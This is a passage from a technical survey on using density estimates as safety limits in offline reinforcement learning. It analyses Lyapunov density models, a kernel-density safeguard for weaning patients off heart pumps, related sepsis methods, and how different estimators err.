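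Training only on recent data creates a different problem for a familiarity floor. *DeCoFlow* (2026), a study of inspecting industrial products as new types arrive, reports that density models forget earlier data more severely than other networks do. A robot's flow could therefore assign low density to states that its dynamics model learned well long ago, and the floor would reject them, making the controller too cautious. Forgetting can also leave the density of a region too high, because the new data do not constrain the estimate there.

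*DeCoFlow* gives each product type its own parameters inside the coupling layers, which stay invertible whatever their networks compute. This is harder to apply to a changing policy, which has no clear boundaries between tasks. Replaying old samples is easier, but it can make the density estimate less precise. A program that enforces both a cap and a floor on density could train one flow on recent states for the cap and another on all the data used to train its dynamics model for the floor.

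## Staying near the data with Lyapunov density models

A flow trained on all the stored data can estimate how familiar an action is, but not whether familiar actions will still be available afterwards. Kang and colleagues combine the flow with the stored transitions, so that they can require a minimum familiarity at every step ahead. They call the result a Lyapunov density model (LDM). The name comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function is like an energy level that a controller can always keep from rising.

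### Why a step-by-step floor fails

Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction. Turning left leads through a narrow passage to a dead end, where the robot can only wait, and turning right leads to a loop that it can circle forever. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of a state-action pair in the stored data, and let the controller permit only actions with a density of at least $c = 0.1$. Turning left has a density of 0.25 and turning right 0.15, so both are permitted. Driving through the passage also has a density of 0.25, but waiting at the dead end has a density of only 0.01 because the operators usually switched the robot off there. A controller that checks one step at a time can therefore turn left, drive through the passage and end up with no permitted action.

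Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls a state irrecoverable if it is acceptable in itself but leads to a violation whatever the agent does next, and the passage is such a state.

Planning several steps ahead would help at this junction, but Kang and colleagues show that no fixed planning horizon is always enough. In their example, an agent starts at 0 on a number line and earns more reward for moving right. The data contain steps from 0 out to $-H$ and to $H$, all equally common, but no steps back. At the left end, the one common action is to stay. At the right end, the same probability is divided among many actions.

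With $H = 10$ and 100 actions at the right end, each ordinary step has a density of 0.045 and each action at the right end has a density of 0.00045. A planner that checks ten steps ahead finds a familiar path to the right and takes the first step, after which every familiar action leads towards the right end. A horizon of 11 would avoid this trap, but it would fail if the line were one step longer. Typical planners look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the length of a full task.

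### Two conditions and a short proof

Assume that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, $s' = f(s,a)$. A continuous function $G(s,a)$ is an LDM if it meets two conditions for every pair:

1. $G(s,a) \ge -\log P(s,a)$.
2. In the next state $s'$ there is an action $a'$ with $G(s',a') \le G(s,a)$.

The controller may take only actions with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$. Suppose the first pair $(s_0,a_0)$ satisfies this. By the second condition, the next state offers an action $a_1$ with

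$$G(s_1,a_1) \le G(s_0,a_0) \le -\log c.$$

The same argument applies at $s_1$ and at every later state, so the controller always has a permitted action. By the first condition, each permitted pair satisfies $-\log P(s_t,a_t) \le G(s_t,a_t) \le -\log c$, so $P(s_t,a_t) \ge c$.

Many functions meet both conditions, and some forbid more than necessary. The least restrictive one is

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ -\log P(s_t,a_t).$$

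Every path has a point of lowest density. This $G$ records the lowest density on the best path available, written as a negative logarithm.

### Running the backup

To compute this function, a program starts with $G = -\log P$ and repeatedly applies the backup

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\ \gamma\,\min_{a'} G(s',a')\right\}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the junction gives the following values. The floor of 0.1 corresponds to a limit of $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$.

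| State and action | Density | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Passage, drive on | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Dead end, wait | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Junction, turn right | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Loop, circle | 0.34 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The first round raises the value of driving on, because the only action at the dead end has a value of 4.61. The second round passes this value back to the left turn, whose value now exceeds the limit. A third round changes nothing. Each round takes one more future step into account, and with $\gamma = 1$ the values can only rise. A program that stops too early therefore still allows some irrecoverable states.

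A discount factor below 1 also makes the floor less strict about low densities far ahead. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a density of 0.01 ten steps ahead counts as $0.01^{0.9^{10}} \approx 0.20$ and passes the floor. A footnote in the paper describes this effect backwards. In a continuous space the density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm negative. The discount then raises $G$ towards zero, so over an endless path a floor above 1 would reject every action.

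The share of the data that an LDM allows depends on the policy that collected it. Kang and colleagues computed LDMs for a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, a high density floor allowed only a small region around the centre, whereas most of the high-density region was still allowed when a noisy stabilising controller had collected the data.

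### How one density error spreads

The backup copies errors along with correct values. Suppose the flow estimates the density of circling the loop as 0.02 instead of 0.34. The value of circling rises to 3.91, and so does the value of turning right. Both turns at the junction now exceed the limit, although the right turn is fine. In a larger map, the same error would rule out every route that depends on the loop.

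An overestimate is more dangerous. If the flow assigns a density of 0.2 to waiting at the dead end, the value of waiting falls to 1.61. Driving on and turning left then also have this value, so both pass. The left turn looks better than the right turn, which has a value of 1.90. Checking the density at the junction would not reveal the problem, because the flow's estimates for the left turn and the passage are exactly right.

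Errors do not add up along a path, however, because the backup selects values rather than summing them. If every density estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth and the backup is exact, $G$ is off by at most $\log 2$. A floor of 0.2 on the estimates then guarantees a true density of at least 0.1. But at the junction, this margin would also forbid the right turn.

Taking the minimum over actions favours those whose density is overestimated. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all with a true density of 0.01, and the flow's errors in log density are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum comes from the action whose density is most overestimated, which typically makes the state look about 4.7 times as familiar as it is. A bridge between separate regions of a flow could cause a much larger error. To counter this, Kang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that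 raises $G$ for actions outside the data.

### Guarantees for a learned model

In practice a neural network has to learn $G$ from stored transitions, which adds fitting errors to the errors of the flow. Let $E$ be the flow's estimate of $-\log P$ and $G^*$ the exact result of the backup for that estimate. After $K$ rounds, Kang and colleagues bound the average error over the data by

$$\|\hat G_K - G^*\|_P \le \frac{R\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K \max_{s,a}|E - G^*|,$$

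where $\epsilon$ is the largest average fitting error in any round. They define $R$ as the largest factor by which the density can rise along a path. The proof needs the opposite ratio, the largest factor by which it can fall.

The junction example shows that $R$ must cover falls in density as well as rises. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the network's only fitting error is 0.1 at the dead end in every round, then $\epsilon = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The density can rise by a factor of at most 2.3, from turning right to circling. With $R = 2.3$, the bound approaches 0.023 after many rounds, which is below the actual average error of 0.044. The density can fall by a factor of 25, and $R = 25$ gives a valid bound of 0.25. The guarantee is therefore weak when a path leads from very common pairs to very rare ones, and the floor is meant to block those paths.

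The discounted LDM's guarantee on density weakens over time, even with a perfect flow and no fitting error. It ensures only that $\log P(s_t,a_t) \ge \gamma^{-t}\log c$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a floor of $c = 0.1$ guarantees a density of just 0.0019 after 100 steps. With $\gamma = 1$ the guarantee doesn't weaken, but it requires the density and the LDM to almost agree after a fixed number of steps, as they may in a stable system.

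This result also includes the fitting error divided by $c$. A bound on the average error limits the error at rare pairs only weakly, since an average of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 at a pair with density 0.1 and 1 at a pair with density 0.01. Lowering the floor thus weakens the guarantee in two ways, because the agent may visit rarer pairs and the program estimates their values less accurately.

### Three simulated control tasks

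Kang and colleagues tested the method on a one-legged hopping robot that had to reach a target position, a lunar lander that had to reach a landing pad, and a simulated patient whose blood glucose had to stay near 140. Noisy expert controllers generated the data for the first two tasks, and a standard feedback controller generated the glucose data.

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Stored transitions | Test runs |
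|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | 50 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | 20 |
| Glucose | 2 | 1 | 1 million | 100 |

The program first trains a flow on the stored pairs. It then trains $G$ together with a policy trained to find the action with the lowest $G$, since trying every continuous action is impossible. A separate network predicts the next state. At each step the controller samples 1,024 random actions, or 8,000 for the lander, and discards those with $G$ above the limit. It takes the remaining action with the best predicted reward. If none remains, it follows the policy that minimises $G$. At the junction with the underestimated loop, that policy would still turn right, because 3.91 is lower than 4.61.

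The baselines used the same kind of controller with a minimum on the flow's density, a limit on the disagreement among five prediction networks, or no limit. With each method at its best threshold, the LDM achieved the highest reward on all three tasks, over five random seeds. The density minimum and the disagreement limit did better than no limit, which rarely succeeded.

The threshold had a large effect. When it was low, the hopper exploited errors in the prediction network and fell over, and when it was high, the hopper stood still, which kept it in familiar states but was useless. Kang and colleagues chose thresholds by the share of stored pairs below them, which avoids the problem of units. But finding the best threshold required trying many, and on a real robot the low ones would cause falls.

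Two details of the experiments favour the LDM. The controllers planned only one step ahead, so the density floor could not take later steps into account. For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues also marked the points where an episode ended early as very unfamiliar by giving them a log density three standard deviations below the lowest in the data. The density baseline apparently used the flow's estimates unchanged. Since the paper uses the failure rate to measure how often the agent leaves the data, some of the LDM's advantage on these tasks may come from the labels. The glucose task had no such labels, so it is a fairer comparison.

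### When the outcome of an action is random

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. Suppose the right turn leads to the loop 95% of the time, but the robot slips into the passage in the other 5%. Kang and colleagues fit $G$ by least squares, which averages the backup over the outcomes in the data. The right turn's value is then $0.95 \times 1.90 + 0.05 \times 4.61 \approx 2.03$, which is under the limit of 2.30. The controller would allow the turn, although one trip in 20 ends in the dead end. If the backup used the worst possible outcome instead, the controller would reject the turn, but in many environments it would also reject almost every other action.

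Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, include the average over next states directly in the backup. This makes the definition fit random dynamics but does not restore the guarantee. For the slippery turn, the average value of the next state is only 1.26, so the maximum stays at 1.90 and the slip does not affect it.

SAS also replaces the density of the data with the visitation density of the current policy, which it estimates from trajectories that a trained model generates. It needs no further training. The model generates several trajectories, and SAS keeps the one whose lowest density is highest. It then gives the model a short piece of that trajectory as an example to follow.

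On 12 simulated robot tasks, adding SAS to an existing agent lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the permitted maximum, with almost the same reward. The number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three, but on one of those three the cost rose from 1.12 to 1.27. SAS also can't repair an agent that always fails. For a hopper agent trained on mediocre data, every episode still ended in failure.

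### Familiar hazards

An LDM keeps the agent near its data, whatever the data contain. If the loop crossed a spot where the robot often hit a shelf, circling would still have the lowest $G$ in the table. The early-ending labels partly fixed this by making failures count as unfamiliar even if they were common.

Han and colleagues attribute the good results of SAS without cost information to the data sets, in which experts mostly stay in safe regions. They also derive a cost limit from a minimum visitation density, but that step does not hold in general, because a policy that spends all its time on one costly state-action pair has a high density there and would meet the minimum.

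One response is to count only safe behaviour as familiar. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* describes a filter that keeps a robot close to safe demonstrations. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, treat expert demonstrations as the familiar region but also train the model that predicts future states on less successful attempts. The robot can then predict what happens just outside the expert data and steer back. Kang and colleagues instead use one data set to determine both where the predictions are reliable and where the agent may go.

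Another response is to learn about hazards separately. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) trains a safety score on both safe and unsafe trajectories, and scores familiar states higher than unfamiliar ones even when both are safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) treat two things as hazards, failures that a classifier has learned to recognise and predictions too uncertain to trust. A backup similar to an LDM's then finds the states from which the robot can avoid both.

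Their experiments also compare a flow with an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next state. When the networks disagree, the prediction is probably unreliable. In a simulated driving task, the training data contained no unsafe states at all:

| Measure of familiarity | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow density of the state | 99% | 56% |
| Flow density of state and action | 98% | 87% |
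| Ensemble disagreement | 93% | 95% |

Using the density of the state alone worked badly because, in unfamiliar situations, the prediction model often predicted a familiar-looking next state. This is a strong reason to put the floor on the density of state-action pairs, as an LDM does.

In a second task, a robot arm had to use camera images to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling it. It failed in 41% of trials without a filter and in 28% with a filter trained only on successes, which had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. Combining known failures with a flow's density reduced the failure rate to 24%, and combining them with ensemble disagreement reduced it to 20%. A simpler measure of ensemble variance had the lowest failure rate, 18%, but left 28% of trials unfinished, compared with 8% for the disagreement measure.

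Seo and colleagues use held-out trajectories to set the threshold so that a new trajectory from the same source passes on nearly all its steps with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar situations. They too caution that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes. Its filter becomes more conservative when the errors grow, even if the data density has not changed.

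Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite the LDM but return to looking one step ahead, giving the policy a bonus for actions whose next state has a high density. They add noise to stored states during training so that the agent practises returning to the data. Over 15 data sets for simulated walking and hopping, their method averaged 89.0 points, compared with 86.2 for the best earlier method. On six maze tasks it scored 68.6, against 68.5. These scores measure reward, not how well the agent avoids irrecoverable states. At the warehouse junction the bonus would favour the right turn, but only because the loop is more common in the data than the passage. If the passage were more common, the bonus would favour the left turn, because it ignores the dead end one step later.

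## A kernel density safeguard for weaning patients off heart pumps

A designer can tune a familiarity floor by trial and error in a simulator, where a falling robot does no harm, but not on patients in intensive care. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, train an agent from hospital records alone. Their method, CORMPO, uses a kernel density estimate to discourage the agent from entering situations that the records rarely contain. The density term is part of the reward, so it also affects the estimated value of earlier decisions. This can help the agent avoid dead ends that a one-step threshold misses, but the rest of the reward can outweigh the density term if it is high enough.

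### The task and the records

The device is a small pump that moves blood from the heart's left ventricle into the aorta. Doctors use it for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to supply the organs. Historically, 50 to 80% of patients with this condition have died. As the heart recovers, doctors wean the patient by lowering the pump through its eight levels, from P9 down to P2, and checking the response after each step. The manufacturer suggests steps of two levels, but care teams decide the timing, and practice varies widely.

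The agent chooses a pump level every hour. It can't experiment on patients, so it learns from records. These leave out surgery and drugs, so the same recorded state and pump level can lead to different outcomes. This noise is the main argument for using density. MOPO, another approach, penalises uncertain predictions, so noisy outcomes can lead it to penalise even well-documented situations. A density estimate depends only on how many similar records exist.

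The data cover 379 patients, with an average of 65.5 hours each. They contain 12 measurements for every ten minutes, including blood pressure, heart rate and pump speed. Each state covers one hour, so it contains 6 × 12 = 72 measurements plus the pump level, or 73 numbers in total.

### From stored hours to a change in reward

For each query, the density estimate applies a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 to only the 100 nearest of about 12,000 stored state-action pairs. At the convergence rate given earlier for kernel estimates, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth in 73 dimensions would take more than $10^{19}$ times as much data. The values are therefore unlikely to be accurate densities, but they can still measure how far a query is from the nearest stored pairs. For example, the log density is 8 units higher when every neighbour is three bandwidths away than when every neighbour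 is five bandwidths away.

CORMPO changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\left[\tau - \log\hat p(s,a)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\lambda$ the strength of the density term. Pairs below the threshold lose reward and pairs above it gain some. On the real data $\lambda$ was 0.005, so a difference of 8 units changes the reward by 0.04. The physiological reward, which reflects blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility (how strongly the blood pressure pulses), ranges from -2 to 2.

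The pump level is only one of the 73 coordinates, so the density estimate depends more on the patient's state than on the treatment. If all the nearby records have the same pump level and the program doesn't rescale it, choosing a level three steps away lowers the log density by 4.5, which adds a penalty of 0.0225. The training reward also contains a direct penalty for jumps of more than two levels, which is 3 for the same choice. This direct penalty probably does far more to keep the treatment smooth.

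The density term may also discourage weaning slightly. The state includes the pump's speed over the past hour, and each level has a fixed speed. Doctors usually keep the same level from one hour to the next, so a lower level is typically the rarer choice.

In the formula as written, the threshold does not affect which policy is best, because it subtracts the same amount, $\lambda\tau$, from every reward and all episodes have the same length. Tumay and colleagues nevertheless report that results are sensitive to it. Their code may differ from the formula, or the shift may affect how well the networks train. The threshold would affect the choice of policy if the program dropped the bonus and subtracted only $\lambda\max(0,\tau-\log\hat p)$.

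### Results with simulated patients

Each policy ran for 1,000 six-hour episodes in a "digital twin", a neural network trained on the records to predict a patient's next hour. The results are averages over five random seeds. Behavioural cloning copies the doctors. MBPO learns from a predictive model without a safeguard, and SVR lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. For the first row, the twin replayed the doctors' recorded decisions.

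| Policy | Physiological reward | Action change penalty (lower is better) | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO with KDE | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| CORMPO with a flow | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.155 |

The weaning score rewards lowering the pump level while the patient is stable and penalises raising it. CORMPO's score corresponds to a net reduction of about one level in six stable hours, and MBPO and SVR came close to that score. The weaning bonus had a weight of zero in training on the real data, so it does not explain CORMPO's score.

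CORMPO earned the highest reward, but its lead of 0.157 over SVR is about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.106 and 0.152). Replacing the kernel estimate with a normalising flow removed the lead. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the method needs to be calibrated for each density estimator. This is plausible because a flow's log densities can have a very different range from a kernel estimate's, so the same $\lambda$ would have a different effect.

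A test on synthetic data isolates the density term better. The researchers generated 5,000 episodes with the twin and added noise to 80% of the transitions. They set the weights on action changes and weaning to zero, which left the density term as CORMPO's main addition to MBPO. CORMPO earned 1.223, compared with 1.064 for MBPO and 0.947 for MOPO. The result supports the argument that an uncertainty penalty is too cautious when the data are noisy.

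The final scores came from the twin, not from patients, so they are not clinical evidence. The researchers also used the twin to choose CORMPO's settings, so the agent may benefit from the twin's mistakes. The twin is less accurate when the pump level changes, which is when accuracy matters most for weaning. Its average error across all measurements was 7.47 when the level changed and 4.90 when it stayed constant. When the twin replayed the doctors' decisions, the rewards were mostly higher than those calculated from the patients' real measurements, by up to 60%. Errors of that size make CORMPO's 23% lead over the doctors hard to interpret. The researchers devised the clinical measures themselves and plan to have intensive care doctors review them.

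### What the guarantee requires

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return and $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ its return in the learned model with the density term included. Tumay and colleagues prove that

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{\gamma c\,\epsilon + \beta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad c = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model error that remains even in dense regions and $\beta$ grows with the bonuses for common pairs. The proof assumes that any further model error is at most proportional to how far the log density falls below $\tau$. That makes low density a warning of bad predictions, which is reasonable but untested here.

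With rewards between -2 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $c$ is 200. A remaining error of 0.01 then lowers the guaranteed return by 198, when no return can exceed 200. The theorem also sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma c$ times the constant of proportionality, so at $\lambda = 0.005$ the model error, which can be as large as 2, could rise by only 0.000025 for each unit of missing log density. The theorem explains why a density penalty can help, but it gives no useful guarantee for this pump controller.

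### What a percentile threshold does

Tumay and colleagues set $\tau$ as a percentile of the log densities of held-out records. Using a percentile avoids the problem of units, as it did for the LDM. They used the 20th percentile for the synthetic data and the 35th for the real data, where the training and held-out records differed more.

Suppose the threshold is set at the milder 5th percentile and the density term only penalises. Of 1,000 held-out hours of ordinary care, 50 fall below the threshold by construction, whether or not anything was wrong with the treatment. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 hours belong to patients whose doctors correctly wean them unusually fast because the pump is damaging their red blood cells, and that 16 of those 20 hours fall below the threshold. The program then penalises 80% of the correct treatment for these patients but only 3.5% of the hours for everyone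 else, a difference that the overall rate of 5% doesn't show.

The penalties also add up over time. If low-density hours were independent, 26% of six-hour episodes would contain at least one with the threshold at the 5th percentile, and 92% with it at the 35th. Low-density hours probably cluster in the same patients, so fewer patients would be penalised, but each more often.

The program should set the percentile on held-out data. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, use a similar kernel safeguard for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They search for the threshold that a chosen share of the stored samples falls below. But each stored sample sits at the centre of its own bump, which raises its estimated density. If a sample has 100 neighbours, all three bandwidths away, its own bump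 contributes almost as much as all the others together. A new patient in the same place gets only about half the density, so the safeguard rejects a larger share of new cases than the chosen one. Held-out hours from patients who are also in the training data would cause a milder form of this error, so the program should hold out whole patients.

Like the threshold of Seo and colleagues, even a well-calibrated percentile limits only false alarms, not the number of dangerous treatments that pass.

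### Danger or an uncommon patient

Sometimes a treatment is rare because doctors know it is dangerous. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that policies trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively, and many still die. The data contained almost no untreated cases, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment might be better than treatments with known bad outcomes. A density penalty would rightly discourage that recommendation.

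In other cases the patient is uncommon and the treatment is right. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) warns that removing rare actions from the data can discard valuable interventions. It is often impossible to tell from the records alone which case applies. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) studies a sepsis benchmark that treats an action as supported only if doctors took it more than 20 times in the same state. The doctors' own policy has a 48% chance of using at least one rarer action during a stay. The supported data are compatible with a survival rate for this policy of 42% if every such action were fatal, 78% if rare actions worked like the average common one, and 89% in the best case.

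The records may contain unsafe care, and even common treatments can be harmful, so Yan and colleagues add separate limits on oxygen saturation and urine output. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) stress in *MedGym* that patients with identical measurements can respond differently to the same treatment. A high density therefore doesn't show that a treatment suits the individual patient.

Part of the problem is that CORMPO estimates the joint density of state and action. Suppose an uncommon kind of patient makes up 0.1% of the records, and doctors give 90% of them a low pump level. A common kind makes up 10%, and doctors give 1% of them that level. The joint density is 0.0009 for the standard treatment of the uncommon patient and 0.001 for the unusual treatment of the common one, so the unusual treatment looks slightly more familiar. The probability of the action given the state is 0.9 in the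 first case and 0.01 in the second, which is a much better guide to what doctors consider appropriate. A low joint density is still a useful warning that the predictive model has seen few such patients.

Checking the density scores separately for each group would expose the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) recommends monitoring the scores of underrepresented classes and testing on patients with new or underrepresented diseases. If the program only advises, it could report a low density to the doctor instead of steering away from the treatment.

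### Bounding actions or steering towards dense states

CPED, an older method, is meant to estimate the density of actions given the state. In *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a normalising flow as the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network generates samples and another learns to tell them from real data. The flow's loss combines the adversarial loss with the usual density loss. The paper calls the result the density of the behaviour policy, but the training and the threshold use state-action pairs, so the flow may in practice estimate something closer to the joint density.

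The researchers avoid pure maximum likelihood partly because it tends to cover every peak in the data, including small ones. Covering small peaks could be an advantage in a medical safeguard, since they may represent groups of uncommon patients. The flow also did poorly in an accuracy test on a single two-dimensional Gaussian with about 12.8 million samples. Its generated points had an average log likelihood of -24.18, compared with -2.89 for real ones. A variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, did worse, at -140.83.

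CPED limits the policy to actions with a density above a threshold, using a penalty that is strict early in training and looser later. It sets the threshold to the average likelihood in each training batch because quantiles are hard to set in high dimensions. This threshold is strict if it applies to every state-action pair. With the average log likelihood as the threshold, 46% of the data from a 20-dimensional Gaussian would fall below it. The average worked better than a fixed threshold of zero on most walking and hopping tasks, but the experiment did not include a tuned quantile.

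DASP, a method from Jiang and colleagues, estimates the density of the next state and rewards actions that lead back to dense states. Its variational model has two encoders, which turn data into a short code. One takes the next state, the other takes the current state and action, and training makes their codes similar. A decoder reconstructs the next state from the code. The same model can therefore predict where an action leads and score how common that outcome is.

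The score is based on a lower bound on the log density, so a loose bound makes a state look rarer than it is. DASP also clips the score at a threshold, so the agent gains nothing from seeking ever more common states. CORMPO's formula does not cap its bonus.

The CPED and DASP papers share 15 test tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets. SPOT, an earlier method that limits actions with a variational estimate of their density, has identical scores in both, which suggests that they use the same scale. The table gives average scores.

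| Method | Nine walking and hopping tasks | Six maze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 |
| CPED | 88.0 | 62.8 |
| DASP | 101.0 | 68.6 |

DASP scored higher than CPED on all nine walking and hopping tasks and on four of the six mazes. The two methods differ in more than their density models, so the variational estimate alone may not explain the gap. CORMPO has no published scores on these tasks, so we don't know whether its kernel estimate would do better or worse than either.

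## How the estimators compare when a safety limit depends on them

No one has tested the eight density models covered so far on a common task. The table shows what each one had to estimate and where its estimate is weakest.

| Case | Estimator | Dimension | Samples | Limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid (De Cooman and Suykens) | Counts | 37 squares | Up to 10,000 transitions | Cap on two squares | Old policies in the buffer, no discount |
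| Vehicles and motor (Qin and colleagues) | KDE | 3 and 6 variables | 2,000 episodes (vehicles) | Caps on stations, low charge and heat | Smoothing error of unknown size |
| Pendulum (De Cooman and Suykens) | KDE | 2 variables | Latest 5,000 states | Cap on one quadrant | Lag, and blurring at the quadrant's edge |
| Robot arm and hand (Zhao and Tresp) | Gaussian mixture | 7 numbers per step, joined over an episode | Whole buffer | None, sets replay order | Only the ranking was used |
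| Constrained exploration (Wolf and colleagues) | 16 Gaussians | 4 variables | At most 16,384 transitions | Average cost, or divergence from a reference policy | Too few samples for the error bound |
| Quadruped (Hu and colleagues) | Flow | 2 or 3 variables | 10,000 goals | None, picks exploration targets | Inflated values on a surface, delay between refits |
| Lyapunov density model (Kang and colleagues) | Flow | 3 to 15 variables | 1 to 8.5 million transitions | Floor on all future steps | One overestimate can make a whole route look familiar |
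| Heart pump (Tumay and colleagues) | KDE on 100 neighbours | 73 variables | About 12,000 pairs | Penalty for low density | Penalises uncommon patients |

The three cases with density caps have at most six variables, and the motor's cap applies to only one of its six. The heart pump has far more variables, but its penalty depends on differences in log density, not on accurate values. So none of these experiments shows that a program can enforce a numerical density cap in a high-dimensional space.

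### Dimension, speed and guarantees

De Cooman and Suykens suggest counts for small discrete spaces, kernel estimates for a few continuous variables, and mixtures or flows for larger spaces, but their experiments cover only counts and kernels. Simple arithmetic supports the advice, although each estimator has a different problem as variables are added.

| Estimator and measure | 2 variables | 6 variables | 30 variables |
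|---|---|---|---|
| Counts: cells with ten bins per variable | 100 | 1 million | $10^{30}$ |
| KDE: data needed to cut the mean squared error to a tenth | 32 times | 316 times | 316 million times |
| Mixture: parameters of five full Gaussians | 29 | 139 | 2,479 |
| Flow: combined error if each coordinate adds 10% | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 17 times |

Five Gaussians may not be enough, even though the mixture's growth looks modest. If each of 30 independent variables has two separate peaks, the joint density has $2^{30}$ peaks, or about a billion. A flow can treat the variables separately, though it will place some probability between the peaks.

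Counts are the fastest to query, since the program only looks up a table entry. A KDE with 10,000 samples in 30 dimensions needs about 300,000 multiplications per query. A flow with six coupling layers, each with a network of two 256-unit layers, needs about 460,000. The flow needs fewer multiplications than the KDE only when the KDE keeps more samples. With 5 million samples, the KDE would need 150 million multiplications.

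When the policy changes, counts and kernel estimates change as soon as the program replaces the old samples, while mixtures and flows must also be retrained. With any of the four, the program can reweight the old samples instead of replacing them. Qin and colleagues note that DualDICE, the ratio method described earlier, could supply the density in their algorithm.

Counts also have the simplest guarantee, because standard confidence limits apply to each state if the samples are independent. The kernel bound of Brogat-Motte and colleagues also covers every state, but only for smooth densities. The L1 bound for maximum likelihood limits only the total error, so it can't guarantee an accurate estimate at a single rare state. It also assumes that the model can match the true density exactly, which a flow with a single Gaussian base can't do when the data form separate regions.

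### Which way each estimator errs

If a density estimate is too low, a breach of a cap can go undetected, and if it is too high, a breach of a familiarity floor can. An estimator can therefore suit one kind of limit and be dangerous for the other.

| Estimator | Often too low | Often too high |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Rare states missing from the sample | Rare states that the sample happens to contain |
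| KDE | Narrow peaks | Just outside the data |
| Mixture | Peaks merged into one broad Gaussian, far tails | Gaps between merged peaks |
| Flow | Regions it has forgotten | Bridges between separate regions |

Because a Gaussian has thin tails, it can underestimate how often a policy visits an outlying state. If the safety limit is a maximum density, this error can make a policy that often visits that state look compliant, whereas if the limit is a minimum density, the error only makes the controller more cautious.

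When a safety limit caps visits to a whole region, such as all temperatures above 90 degrees, counting the visits is enough, as in the example with the physical stop. The count's sampling error depends on the number of independent samples, not on the number of state variables. A density model is necessary only if the cap applies to every point of a continuous space.

A familiarity floor needs a model, preferably one that falls to zero away from the data. A KDE with a bounded kernel, such as the Epanechnikov kernel, gives a density of exactly zero to any state more than one bandwidth from every sample, so the floor rejects all such states. This works poorly in 30 dimensions, where two independent draws from a standard Gaussian are typically 7.7 units apart. A narrow kernel would reject almost every new state, and a wide one would hardly distinguish between them.

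### A test against known densities

The experiments in the table measure reward, exploration or violations. Venugopal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Time Score Estimators*, compared density estimates directly with known values. Their models estimate a conditional density, which describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$d(s^+|s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_{t+1}=s^+\,|\,s,a).$$

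Averaging over starting pairs gives the ordinary visitation density:

$$d(s^+) = (1-\gamma)\,\iota(s^+) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[d(s^+|s_0,a_0)\right].$$

For the warehouse robot, the conditional density of the charging bay is 0.5 after moving from the aisle and 0.25 after staying there. The robot moves with probability 0.25, so the average is 0.3125. Multiplying by $\gamma = 0.8$ gives 0.25, as before. A conditional estimate could also be useful before the robot acts, because it shows how much each choice would add to future visits.

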